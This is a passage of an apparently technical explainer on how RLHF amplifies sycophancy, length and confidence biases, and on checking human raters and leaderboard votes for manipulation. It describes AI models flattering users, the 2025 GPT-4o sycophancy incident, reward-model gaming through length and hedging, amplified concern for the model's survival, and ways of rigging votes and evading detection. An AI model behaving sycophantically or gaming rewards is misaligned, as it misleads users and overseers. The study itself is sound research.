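The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, and the reward model has enough data to learn the bonus exactly.
- Apart from the bonus, agreeing and correcting answers have the same range of scores. If raters also reward accuracy, only the difference between the two effects matters. If accuracy were worth 0.405 to them as well, the habit would stay at 10%.
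- Training reaches the exact optimum. Real runs usually stop earlier, so the change is smaller.
- The developer trains for one round. If the next round starts from the new policy and uses it as the reference, the habit can grow further.

### The condition for a behaviour to grow

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes any unwanted behaviour more common. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The exact solution multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by the average of these weights, $Z(x)$. The behaviour's new frequency is therefore the average of $g \cdot e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy, divided by $Z(x)$. Subtracting the old frequency leaves a covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to be high together:

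$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

(Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of the penalty strength, so their formula contains $\beta r$ instead.)

The behaviour becomes more common exactly when it goes together with high weights among the answers that the reference policy already gives. Now let $p$ be the behaviour's original frequency, $m_1$ the average weight of answers that show it, and $m_0$ the average weight of the rest. The change becomes

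$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

In the worked example, if $m_0$ is set to 1, $m_1$ is 7.6 and $Z$ is 1.66. The habit then rises by 0.09 × 6.6 / 1.66, or 36 percentage points, from 10% to 46%.

The factor $p(1-p)$ partly protects a model that almost always rejects a false belief. If the reference policy agrees with the belief only once in 1,000 answers, the same bonus raises the rate to less than 1%. The largest changes occur on questions where the reference policy already agrees fairly often and disagrees fairly often.

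When the KL penalty is strong, the direction of change depends only on average scores. Sycophancy grows if agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones, which Shapira and colleagues call a positive mean reward gap. When the penalty is weak, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten correcting answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3. The averages are 1 and 0.3, and with $\beta$ at 2 the odds of agreeing rise by about a fifth. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the odds of agreeing fall by a factor of about 2,200 because of the rare high-scoring corrections. A developer who has measured only average scores can therefore wrongly predict whether training with a weak penalty will increase or reduce sycophancy.

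Best-of-N sampling, in which a developer draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, follows a similar rule. The behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it tend to rank high among the model's own answers, and a larger N makes the very top of the ranking matter more.

### When raters' choices produce the gap

Only some comparisons reveal how raters value agreement against correction, namely those that pair an agreeing answer $y_1$ with a correcting answer $y_0$. Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias on a prompt as the average log-odds in these mixed pairs:

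$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1)}\right]$$

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices and data is unlimited, $B(x)$ equals the mean reward gap. In the worked example, both are 0.405.

Raters can prefer agreement in most mixed pairs without making $B(x)$ positive, because a heavy defeat counts for more than a narrow win. Suppose nine agreeing answers in ten beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of mixed pairs. But the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09, so weak optimisation makes the model slightly less sycophantic.

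Raters' choices often don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the learned gap can differ from $B(x)$. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four answers in which the raters' bias is 0.32 but the learned gap is −0.07. They also proved that a large enough bias always produces a positive gap. If every choice probability lies between 10% and 90%, a bias of 0.405 is enough as long as the reward model's predictions on mixed pairs are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average. That accuracy is hard for a real reward model to reach, but the gap can be positive without it.

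Raters may share a bias towards answers that agree with the user, whether the user supports a policy or opposes it. Collecting equal numbers of prompts from supporters and opponents wouldn't remove this bias, because a model that always agreed with the user would still fit all of the labels.

Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistaken beliefs have the strongest effect when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. If so, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users should produce more sycophancy than ratings by independent annotators. Anthropic's early data could have had the same weakness, since its raters judged their own conversations. Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture. A developer could test it by asking one group of people to judge answers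 to another group's prompts.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how common a positive gap is, using trivia and common-misconception questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?".

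They then used best-of-N sampling on a separate model. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on the others. This is good support for the predicted direction, because the researchers had measured the gap on answers from a different model. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before, but this is weaker evidence because it comes from a single pair of models.

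The 30% to 40% range is less certain. The researchers got agreeing answers by instructing the model to support the user, and corrections by telling it to put accuracy first. The two sets of answers may therefore also differ in warmth or assertiveness, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap could come from style. On the remaining 60% to 70% of prompts, the reward models scored corrections higher on average, so whether sycophancy grows overall depends on which prompts a developer trains on and how large the gaps are.

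*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) supports the main finding in newer reward models. It tested five, including the leader of a public ranking, using only questions on which the model gave the correct answer its highest score. When a wrong suggestion from the user was added, the models preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. A high ranking therefore doesn't mean that a reward model will keep favoring the correct answer when a confident user suggests a wrong one.

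### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product involved an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's fullest account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

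The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. But the company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably added to the increase in sycophancy. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

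Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it alone, but such changes can still cause harm together. Suppose the primary signal scores corrections 0.3 higher than agreeing answers, the thumbs signal scores agreeing answers 0.4 higher, and the total reward is a weighted average of the two. With 20% of the weight on thumbs, corrections lead by 0.16. Once thumbs have more than about 43% of the weight, agreeing answers lead. Several small changes that each shift weight away from the primary signal could together cross that point, even if none would alone.

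The tests before release gave mixed results:

- Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed datasets before any user sees it, generally looked good. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk for a while.
- In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small group of users and compare the results with those of the old one, people seemed to like the update.
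- Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. The favourable A/B tests were weak evidence against sycophancy because they measured success by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which relied on the same kind of judgement used in training. If users like being agreed with, a more sycophantic model should do better on such a test.

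OpenAI released the model over 24 and 25 April. By 27 April it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first statement blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised changes to training and system prompts, more weight on long-term user satisfaction, wider testing by users before release, and more control for users over the model's personality. The longer account, published on 2 May, promised that:

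- behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality could block a release, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative;
- some releases would have an additional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers give feedback before the launch;
- spot checks and hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision;
- OpenAI would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, add evaluations of sycophancy to the release process, and better measure how well models follow its published principles;
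- it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". The two statements include no results from models trained without the thumbs signal and no figures for the weight of each signal. The case is good evidence that a sycophantic model can pass ordinary tests and please users, but weaker evidence that the thumbs signal was the main cause.

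### Length and confident tone

A preference for longer answers is probably the best-documented bias in preference-based training. Raters often find complex answers hard to evaluate and tend to rate longer ones higher, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). This bias can account for much of the apparent improvement from training. In an experiment by Singhal and colleagues (2024), described in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's gain over supervised fine-tuning.

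The growth can be fast. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with ordinary GRPO doubled its average answer on a set of difficult chat prompts from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version of GRPO that rescales rewards to discourage needless length left the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the model's score on the same test from 77.2 to 92.8, so the extra length was not necessary for better answers.

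Not every dataset has a strong length bias. *PIKA* (2025) examined 5,000 prompts, each with five answers ranked by a reward model. It found that the chosen answers were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones and concluded that length was not the dominant factor. But the reward model chose the longest answer for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. By the reasoning of Shapira and colleagues, even a slight link between length and score is enough for optimisation to lengthen answers, so the main question is how much longer they become.

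Developers have also overcorrected for reward models' preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues gave reward models a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem and two correct answers, one of similar length and one almost three times as long. An older reward model couldn't distinguish the correct answer from the wrong one when their lengths were similar, but it often preferred the long correct answer to the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was long than when the two were similar in length.

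Reward models also favour a confident tone. When Fein and colleagues began correct answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the accuracy of five reward models in choosing them over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge. Training on such scores rewards a policy for sounding certain when it is guessing, which makes its mistakes harder for users to notice.

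These tests measured only the reward models, so they do not show where the biases began. Raters' preferences are one likely source, but the choice of training data or the reward model's base language model could also contribute. Whatever the source, the policy learns from the biased scores.

### Bias that enters through the model's own answers

A model can acquire a bias that its raters don't have. In most preference-based training, people compare answers from the model itself, and their labels record which answer is better but not why. If the model's better answers also tend to have some unrelated feature, the labels will favour that feature too.

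Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* with a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained so that its better answers often contained the word "AI". GPT-4.1 judged the answers in place of human raters. In 41% of the resulting preference pairs, only the winning answer contained the word, and in 0.12% only the losing answer did. A survey of human raters showed a similar pattern. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 usually chose the one without the word, so the pattern did not come from a preference for the word itself.

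After training with PPO or DPO, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19% to nearly 100%. Best-of-N sampling also amplified nine other biases, including brand promotion, political propaganda and concern for the model's survival.

Hahm and colleagues then replaced their reward model with four independent ones that preferred answers without the word when the content was similar. Best-of-N sampling still made the word more common, because the answers that contained it were better in other ways. This fits the covariance formula, in which a feature spreads if it correlates with high scores among the model's current answers, whether or not the reward model favours the feature itself. When Hahm and colleagues made the two kinds of answer about equally good, the word no longer spread. With a slight difference in quality, choosing the best of 16 answers still raised its frequency from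 11% to 33%.

The biased labels can also affect other models. Hahm and colleagues used them to train two smaller models whose use of the word was unrelated to answer quality. The word's frequency rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other, both much smaller increases than in the original model.

The known remedies reduce the gain in quality from training. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features kept the word to at most 59% and 67% of answers during PPO. But the policies trained with them beat the original model in only 64% and 70% of comparisons, while a policy that used the word in every answer won more than 90%. Collecting new comparisons over five rounds also slowed the word's spread, because both answers in most new pairs contained it and the labels stopped favouring it, but quality improved more slowly too.

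Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked quality and bias, and they call it an open question whether such links arise in ordinary training. Weak links seem likely, since a model that learned from many sources could easily write its best answers in the style of one of them. Questioning the raters would not reveal the problem, because they chose the better answer each time.

### Penalising agreement, and the need to name a bias

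If developers know about a bias, they can subtract it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic than it was before. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. On prompts that express a false belief, the corrected reward is

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

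where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are again the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. In the worked example, $\lambda$ is 0.2 × ln 7.6, or 0.405. The penalty exactly cancels the bonus, and the model agrees with mistaken users 10% of the time, as before.

Shapira and colleagues proved that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the reference policy, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would produce. The penalty lowers the odds of every agreeing answer by the same factor, so training can still favor some agreeing answers over others, and some corrections over others. Calculating $\lambda$ for every prompt would take too much computation in practice, so they also derived a single penalty for all prompts that express a false belief. That version holds sycophancy steady on average but not necessarily on each prompt.

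The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement. People often state their views indirectly, and an answer can support a view by what it leaves out. Training will favour any agreement the detector misses, since it keeps the bonus and avoids the penalty. A developer also has to know which users are mistaken, because a penalty on all agreement would discourage the model from confirming what is true. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove agreement from their reward models, they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without other losses, such as less agreement with correct ones.

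Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who made a model less sycophantic under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Whether the smallest possible penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one remains untested.

Fein and colleagues had more success with length and hedging. They recorded a reward model's internal activity for answers with and without the unwanted feature, took the average difference, and removed that component before the model calculated its score. Removing three biases together, including one towards answers in certain positions, only lowered average accuracy on a general test from 70.1% to 69.3%.

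All these corrections work only on a bias that a developer has named beforehand. Someone has to define agreement, or write examples with and without hedging, before a program can subtract anything. Even then, removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO with three levels of length penalty and four runs at each level. Between no penalty and the strongest one, they found the following changes:

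| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have judged the penalty a success. Without the penalty, stated confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their levels before training, which indicates that the penalty caused the shift. Hedges add length, so the penalty probably trained the model to omit them. Lamparth and colleagues found no significant change in sycophancy, but they also analysed eight models' answers to people who had described a personal conflict in which they were at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, so a length penalty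 could favour agreement in some settings.

Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere. The same corrected reward model can help one reference policy and harm another, because optimisation depends on each policy's answers. The team recommends training a policy on the corrected reward and measuring several features of its new answers, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. This test would still miss a bias that nobody had thought to measure. None of the 30 published works on correcting biases that the team reviewed had reported enough to rule out that the problem had moved.

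## Checking raters and accounts before using their feedback

Before training on feedback, a developer can check the people and accounts that supplied it. These checks catch many careless raters and crude attacks. They are much less effective against a rater who lies about only one subject, and few of them detect a bias that all the raters share.

### Why most comparisons have no right answer

Most preference pairs have no correct answer that a developer can check a rater's label against, unlike image labels, where a photograph either contains a cat or doesn't. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, point out that careful raters can legitimately prefer different answers, so an unusual label isn't necessarily a mistake. A developer also can't judge a rater by the trained model's performance, because training pools that rater's labels with everyone else's.

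Asking an expert to relabel some of a rater's work helps less than one might expect. Suppose a rater judges a share $\eta$ of comparisons carefully and guesses on the rest. If careful raters prefer the first answer with probability $p$, and the expert prefers it with probability $p_e$, then

$$P(\text{rater and expert agree}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\eta\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

If an expert and a careful rater each have an 88% chance of choosing response A over response B, they agree 79% of the time, while a rater who guesses on a fifth of the comparisons agrees with the expert 73% of the time. If that chance is 60%, the figures are 52.0% and 51.6%, so near-ties give almost no information about how careful a rater is.

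On three of the four public datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even the best possible test would need 100 to 500 expert-checked comparisons per rater to be reasonably reliable. They consider this infeasible as a weekly check on a rater who labels 1,000 comparisons a week. A company with that much expert time available could have the experts label the data instead.

### Identity and provenance

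Public sites that rank models by votes provide useful evidence on identity checks because anyone can vote. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt and votes for the better of two anonymous answers, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and four universities, reports simulated attacks on this ranking. It took 696 votes to move the second-placed model to first place and 1,668 to move the third-placed model there.

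The simulated attacker needed about 110,000 prompts to cast about 45,000 votes, because the site chose which models answered and the attacker voted only when the target seemed to be one of them. A limit on prompts per account would therefore hinder this attack much more than a limit on votes. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users, and it was adding a login and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for automated visitors. Its operators said they knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

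Bot checks alone are weak protection. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports an October 2024 test that bypassed both of the live site's bot checks, sent 100 automated queries, and submitted a vote.

Identity checks make it more expensive to run many accounts, but they don't stop a real person from voting dishonestly from one account. For public datasets, the equivalent check is to record who contributed each pair and when. That record helps only if the developer has some reason to trust the contributor.

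### Limits on how much one account can contribute

Limiting the number of comparisons per account works even when the developer can't tell whether an account is honest. As noted earlier, 100 hostile comparisons could reverse the preference on a question with fewer than about 130 honest ones. If the developer accepts at most 20 comparisons per account on any one subject each week, an attacker with one account can reverse the preference only on questions with fewer than about 26 honest comparisons. The attacker would need five accounts to regain the original effect, so limits depend on identity checks to stop one person from opening several accounts.

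Limits also reduce the amount of data collected. If 20 people supplied 80% of the comparisons in the running example, as happened at Anthropic, a weekly limit of 100 comparisons per account would cut their output from 8,000 to 2,000 and the total from 10,000 to 4,000. Limiting each account's comparisons per subject loses less data, because a productive rater can continue on other subjects.

Limits by subject also help against an attack in which nobody lies. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used more than 100,000 public votes from the same site, now called LMArena, to test three ways of promoting a model. In one, voters write prompts in a language that the model handles unusually well and then vote for the better answer. No test of honesty would catch these voters, because every vote is sincere. Each of the three methods raised a model by at most 15 to 20 places.

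### Golden questions

A golden question is a comparison whose right answer the developer knows in advance. The developer mixes these into a rater's normal work and counts the errors. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that good golden questions have a nearly certain answer and look like the other comparisons. A wrong response proves little when the answer is uncertain, and raters who can spot the golden questions can take care over those alone.

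Liu, Cai and colleagues found candidate golden questions by choosing the pairs on which a reward model was most confident. On most of six datasets, the model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence. They suggest that experts then review the selection. This review matters because a reward model can be biased even when it is confident, and a golden question with the wrong answer would penalise the raters who got it right.

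They also tested golden questions on 90 raters recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each rater judged nine pairs, two of which were golden. For half of the raters, the golden questions were disguised as ordinary ones, and for the rest they included an explicit instruction to pick a particular answer. Raters who passed the disguised questions were right on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. With explicit instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Disguised questions separated good raters from bad ones somewhat better, but with 45 raters in each group and seven pairs per rater, this difference could easily be due to chance.

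Now suppose that every rater in the running example has answered 50 golden questions. An honest rater is right 95% of the time. A hostile rater has the same ability but reverses a tenth of the labels at random, and so is right 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 86% of the time. The binomial distribution gives the share of each that the developer would flag:

| Errors needed for a flag | Honest raters flagged | Hostile raters flagged |
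|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10.4% | 84.7% |
| 6 or more | 3.8% | 71.9% |
| 7 or more | 1.2% | 56.2% |
| 8 or more | 0.3% | 40.1% |

Flagging raters who make six or more errors on the test catches most hostile raters, but most of those flagged may still be honest. If 2 of 100 raters are hostile, the developer can expect to flag 1.4 hostile raters and 3.7 honest ones. A flag therefore justifies a closer look at the rater's work but is weak grounds for dismissal.

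The test is also slow. If each of the 100 raters judges 100 comparisons a week and 5% of those are golden questions, each rater needs ten weeks to answer 50 golden questions. By then a hostile rater has supplied about 1,000 labels.

A rater who reverses labels on only one subject can pass indefinitely. If that subject makes up a tenth of the rater's work and the rater reverses every label on it, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95%, or 14%, the same as before. But if no golden question covers the subject, the rater still answers 95% of the golden questions correctly and has the same 3.8% chance of a flag as an honest rater. The damage is also worse, because the reversed labels all concern the same subject.

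If 5 of the 50 golden questions covered that subject, the chance of a flag would rise to 84%. Checking each subject separately would help more, since an honest rater would get all five wrong about once in three million times. But 50 randomly chosen golden questions would usually include none or one about the product that accounts for 150 of the 10,000 weekly comparisons. A developer therefore has to write golden questions for the subjects someone might want to attack, and replace them regularly so that raters can't learn to recognise them.

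### Paying for care

Part of a rater's pay can also depend on golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues analyse a fixed wage plus a bonus for passing a test made up of these questions. Suppose the bonus is $20 for making at most five errors on 50 golden questions. A careful rater earns the bonus 96% of the time, while a rater who guesses on a fifth of the comparisons is right 86% of the time and earns it only 28% of the time. Careful work therefore earns an extra $13.60 on average.

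Whether the bonus changes raters' behaviour depends on how much effort careful judging takes. A rater who guesses on a fifth of 1,000 comparisons avoids judging 200, so the bonus pays about 7 cents for each comparison judged instead of guessed. If a careful judgement takes a minute, that is about $4 an hour, which is probably too little to stop the guessing. A bonus of $100 would pay about $20 an hour.

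When a test has many questions, a rater who works well above the pass mark can relax slightly and still be almost certain to pass, which limits what the developer gains by adding more questions. With $n$ questions and an all-or-nothing bonus, the developer's loss from being unable to observe care directly shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. With pay that rises steadily with the score, it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no contract can improve on that rate. Going from 50 to 200 questions would cut the loss to about 43% of its original size with a bonus and to 25% with steadily rising pay. Liu, Cai and colleagues still see an advantage in the bonus, because a pass mark gives clearer control over how much care raters take.

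The evidence for these schemes is mostly theoretical. The Prolific experiment offered a bonus to all 90 raters, so it can't show whether the bonus made them more careful. The theory also assumes that raters mislabel only to save effort. An attacker with an outside motive may not care about the bonus, or may earn it by answering honestly on every subject except one.

### Repeated questions

Repeated questions need no known answer. The developer shows a rater the same pair twice and checks whether the choices match. In the model used by Liu, Wang and colleagues, the choices match with probability

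$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\,(1 - \delta)$$

where $\delta$ measures how often even a careful judgement amounts to a guess. With $\delta$ at 0.1, a fully careful rater gives matching choices 95% of the time and one who guesses on a fifth of the comparisons does so 86% of the time. These are the same rates as in the golden question example, so 50 repeated questions would work as well as 50 golden ones for catching careless raters, without any need for experts.

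The result depends on careful people being consistent, and the evidence on that is discouraging. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeated judgements in two existing datasets. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a dataset of harm ratings, raters scored pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Ratings on a 100-point scale may be less stable than choices between two answers, but $\delta$ could well be higher than 0.1 on questions about values.

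Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. For 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each, a 5% rate adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. But 20 repeats don't reliably distinguish careless raters from careful ones. Flagging anyone with three or more mismatches would catch 54% of the raters who guess on a fifth of comparisons and wrongly flag 8% of careful raters.

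Repeating questions to check a rater's consistency won't catch anyone who is consistently wrong. A rater who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice each time, and so will an attacker who always favours the same product.

### Agreement with other raters

Comparing raters with one another can reveal a consistent attacker, as long as most of the other raters are honest and judge the same subject. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) proposes a related method that checks single votes against past results and discards a vote when the losing model's record made it very likely to win. This removes some dishonest votes, but also every honest vote against a strong favorite.

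Agreement between raters is misleading when they share a source of error. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) tested methods that score raters by how their answers agree, using simulated crowds in which up to 20% of raters submitted a language model's answers as their own. Established methods worked well when few raters cheated this way, but became much worse at separating cheaters from honest raters as the share rose, presumably because the cheaters agreed with each other. The paper proposes a method that accounts for the language model's answers, so raters gain little credit for agreement that those answers already explain.

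Working conditions could also push many honest raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained stress, for example after hours of reading distressing material, may start to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. In one of their illustrations, a fifth of the labels come from stressed raters, who choose the comforting answer 15 percentage points more often. This moves the overall preference for that answer from 50% to 53%, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.12. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that difference multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by 3.3.

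Nobody has yet tested this proposal. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present only a hypothesis, an audit method and a plan for a pilot study, and their numbers are assumptions. The direct evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation rather than preference rating. The planned pilot would only test whether their measures of emotional style work on three versions of a public model. Testing the cause would require records that developers rarely publish, such as each rater's hours, recent material and choices over time. A developer with those records could start by comparing the same rater's choices on similar questions early and late in a shift.

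### A cumulative score for each account

Each vote gives little information about an account, but the total over many votes can be informative. Chatbot Arena compares the ratings from each internet address with past ratings of the same models. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a site that ranks models on scientific questions, adopts this method and gives the formula. For each new rating $Y'_i$, the site calculates roughly what share of past ratings in the same situation were at least as high, and calls it $p_i$. It then adds up the surprises:

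$$M_j = -2\sum_{i=1}^{j} \ln p_i$$

The site checks this total at five random points in the account's history and flags the account if any of the five values exceeds a cutoff. The cutoff comes from the chi-squared distribution with $2j$ degrees of freedom, which describes how large $M_j$ would get by chance.

Suppose that past visitors preferred the weaker of two models 12% of the time, and the site codes a vote for it as the higher rating. Each such vote adds about 4.2 to the total, and a vote for the stronger model adds nothing. With the usual 5% error rate divided across the five checks, an account that always votes for the weaker model exceeds the cutoff from its seventh vote onward. But the cutoff rises by about 2 per vote, so an account that votes for the weaker model 40% of the time, over three times the normal rate, will probably never reach it. The formula also detects only unusually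 high ratings, so if the site coded a vote for the stronger model as the higher rating, votes for the weaker model would add nothing.

Attackers can also evade detection by casting some normal votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* reports that when about 20% of an attacker's votes were normal, detection accuracy fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect on the ranking.

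For golden questions, a developer can use a more sensitive score that compares how likely a rater's answers are if the rater is hostile with how likely they are if the rater is honest. With the error rates from the earlier example, each wrong answer adds $\ln(0.14/0.05)$, or 1.03, and each right answer subtracts 0.10. CUSUM, a method for detecting gradual change, uses similar running totals. Six errors in 50 give a score of 1.8, so that result is about six times as likely from the hostile rater as from the honest one. If 2% of raters are hostile, a rater with exactly six errors still has about an 89% chance of being honest, while a rater with eight is slightly more likely to be hostile than honest.

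A cumulative score lets a developer catch persistent deviations that are too small to detect in a single week. It fails if an attacker opens a new account whenever the score gets high, or builds up a good record before starting to cheat. Limits on new accounts and a separate score for recent work reduce both problems.

### What happens when a developer removes inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency by comparing how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much random selections of the same rater's scores varied. They then split the raters at the median and repeatedly drew five raters per prompt from each half and from the whole group.

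The filter therefore excluded half of the raters, far more than a few bad ones. The detailed results also make the 18.6% hard to interpret. The majority flipped on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. If the dataset has 150 prompts, 18.6% is close to the two counts combined, and removing the less consistent half flipped only about 11%. Keeping a random half of the raters would presumably also flip some prompts.

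The more consistent raters scored prompts an average of 13 points higher for harm on a 100-point scale, so a developer who kept only those raters would probably train a more cautious model. But it is unclear whether their judgements were better. Prompts within a theme differ in severity, so a rater who carefully distinguishes mild requests from dangerous ones can look inconsistent by this measure. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way improves the reward model.

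### Whether filtering removes honest minorities

Filtering raters by agreement can remove people who honestly hold a different view. Suppose a fifth of the raters disagree with the majority on some questions, such as whether a blunt answer is rude, and these questions make up 15% of comparisons. If a typical rater matches the majority's label 95% of the time, a minority rater matches it 95% of the time on ordinary questions but only 5% of the time on the disputed ones. The minority rater's overall agreement is then 81.5%, lower than the hostile rater's 86%.

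The following table gives the chance of a flag at six or more failures out of 50, assuming that no golden question covers the attacked subject or the disputed questions:

| Rater | Golden questions | Repeated questions | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with typical views | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Guesses on a fifth of comparisons | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Reverses all labels on one subject, a tenth of the work | 4% | 4% | 72% |
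| Honest, with a minority view on 15% of comparisons | 4% | 4% | 92% |

Only the agreement check catches the attacker who targets one subject, but it is even more likely to flag the honest minority. Removing everyone it flagged would raise the share of labels that support the majority view on disputed questions from 77% to 93%. The score gap would grow from 1.2 to 2.6, so the trained model would treat a contested preference as nearly unanimous.

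Earlier research gives reasons to take this loss seriously. According to the review by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, raters' beliefs and identities affect which language they label as toxic, and models that preserve individual raters' judgements can outperform majority voting on subjective tasks. The objection applies less to repeated questions, which check consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues found that characteristics such as age, education and politics explained very little of the differences in consistency, although they studied only 97 raters. Golden questions are also fairly safe if their answers can be checked, such as whether a link works, but unsafe if the "right" answer is only what most people prefer.

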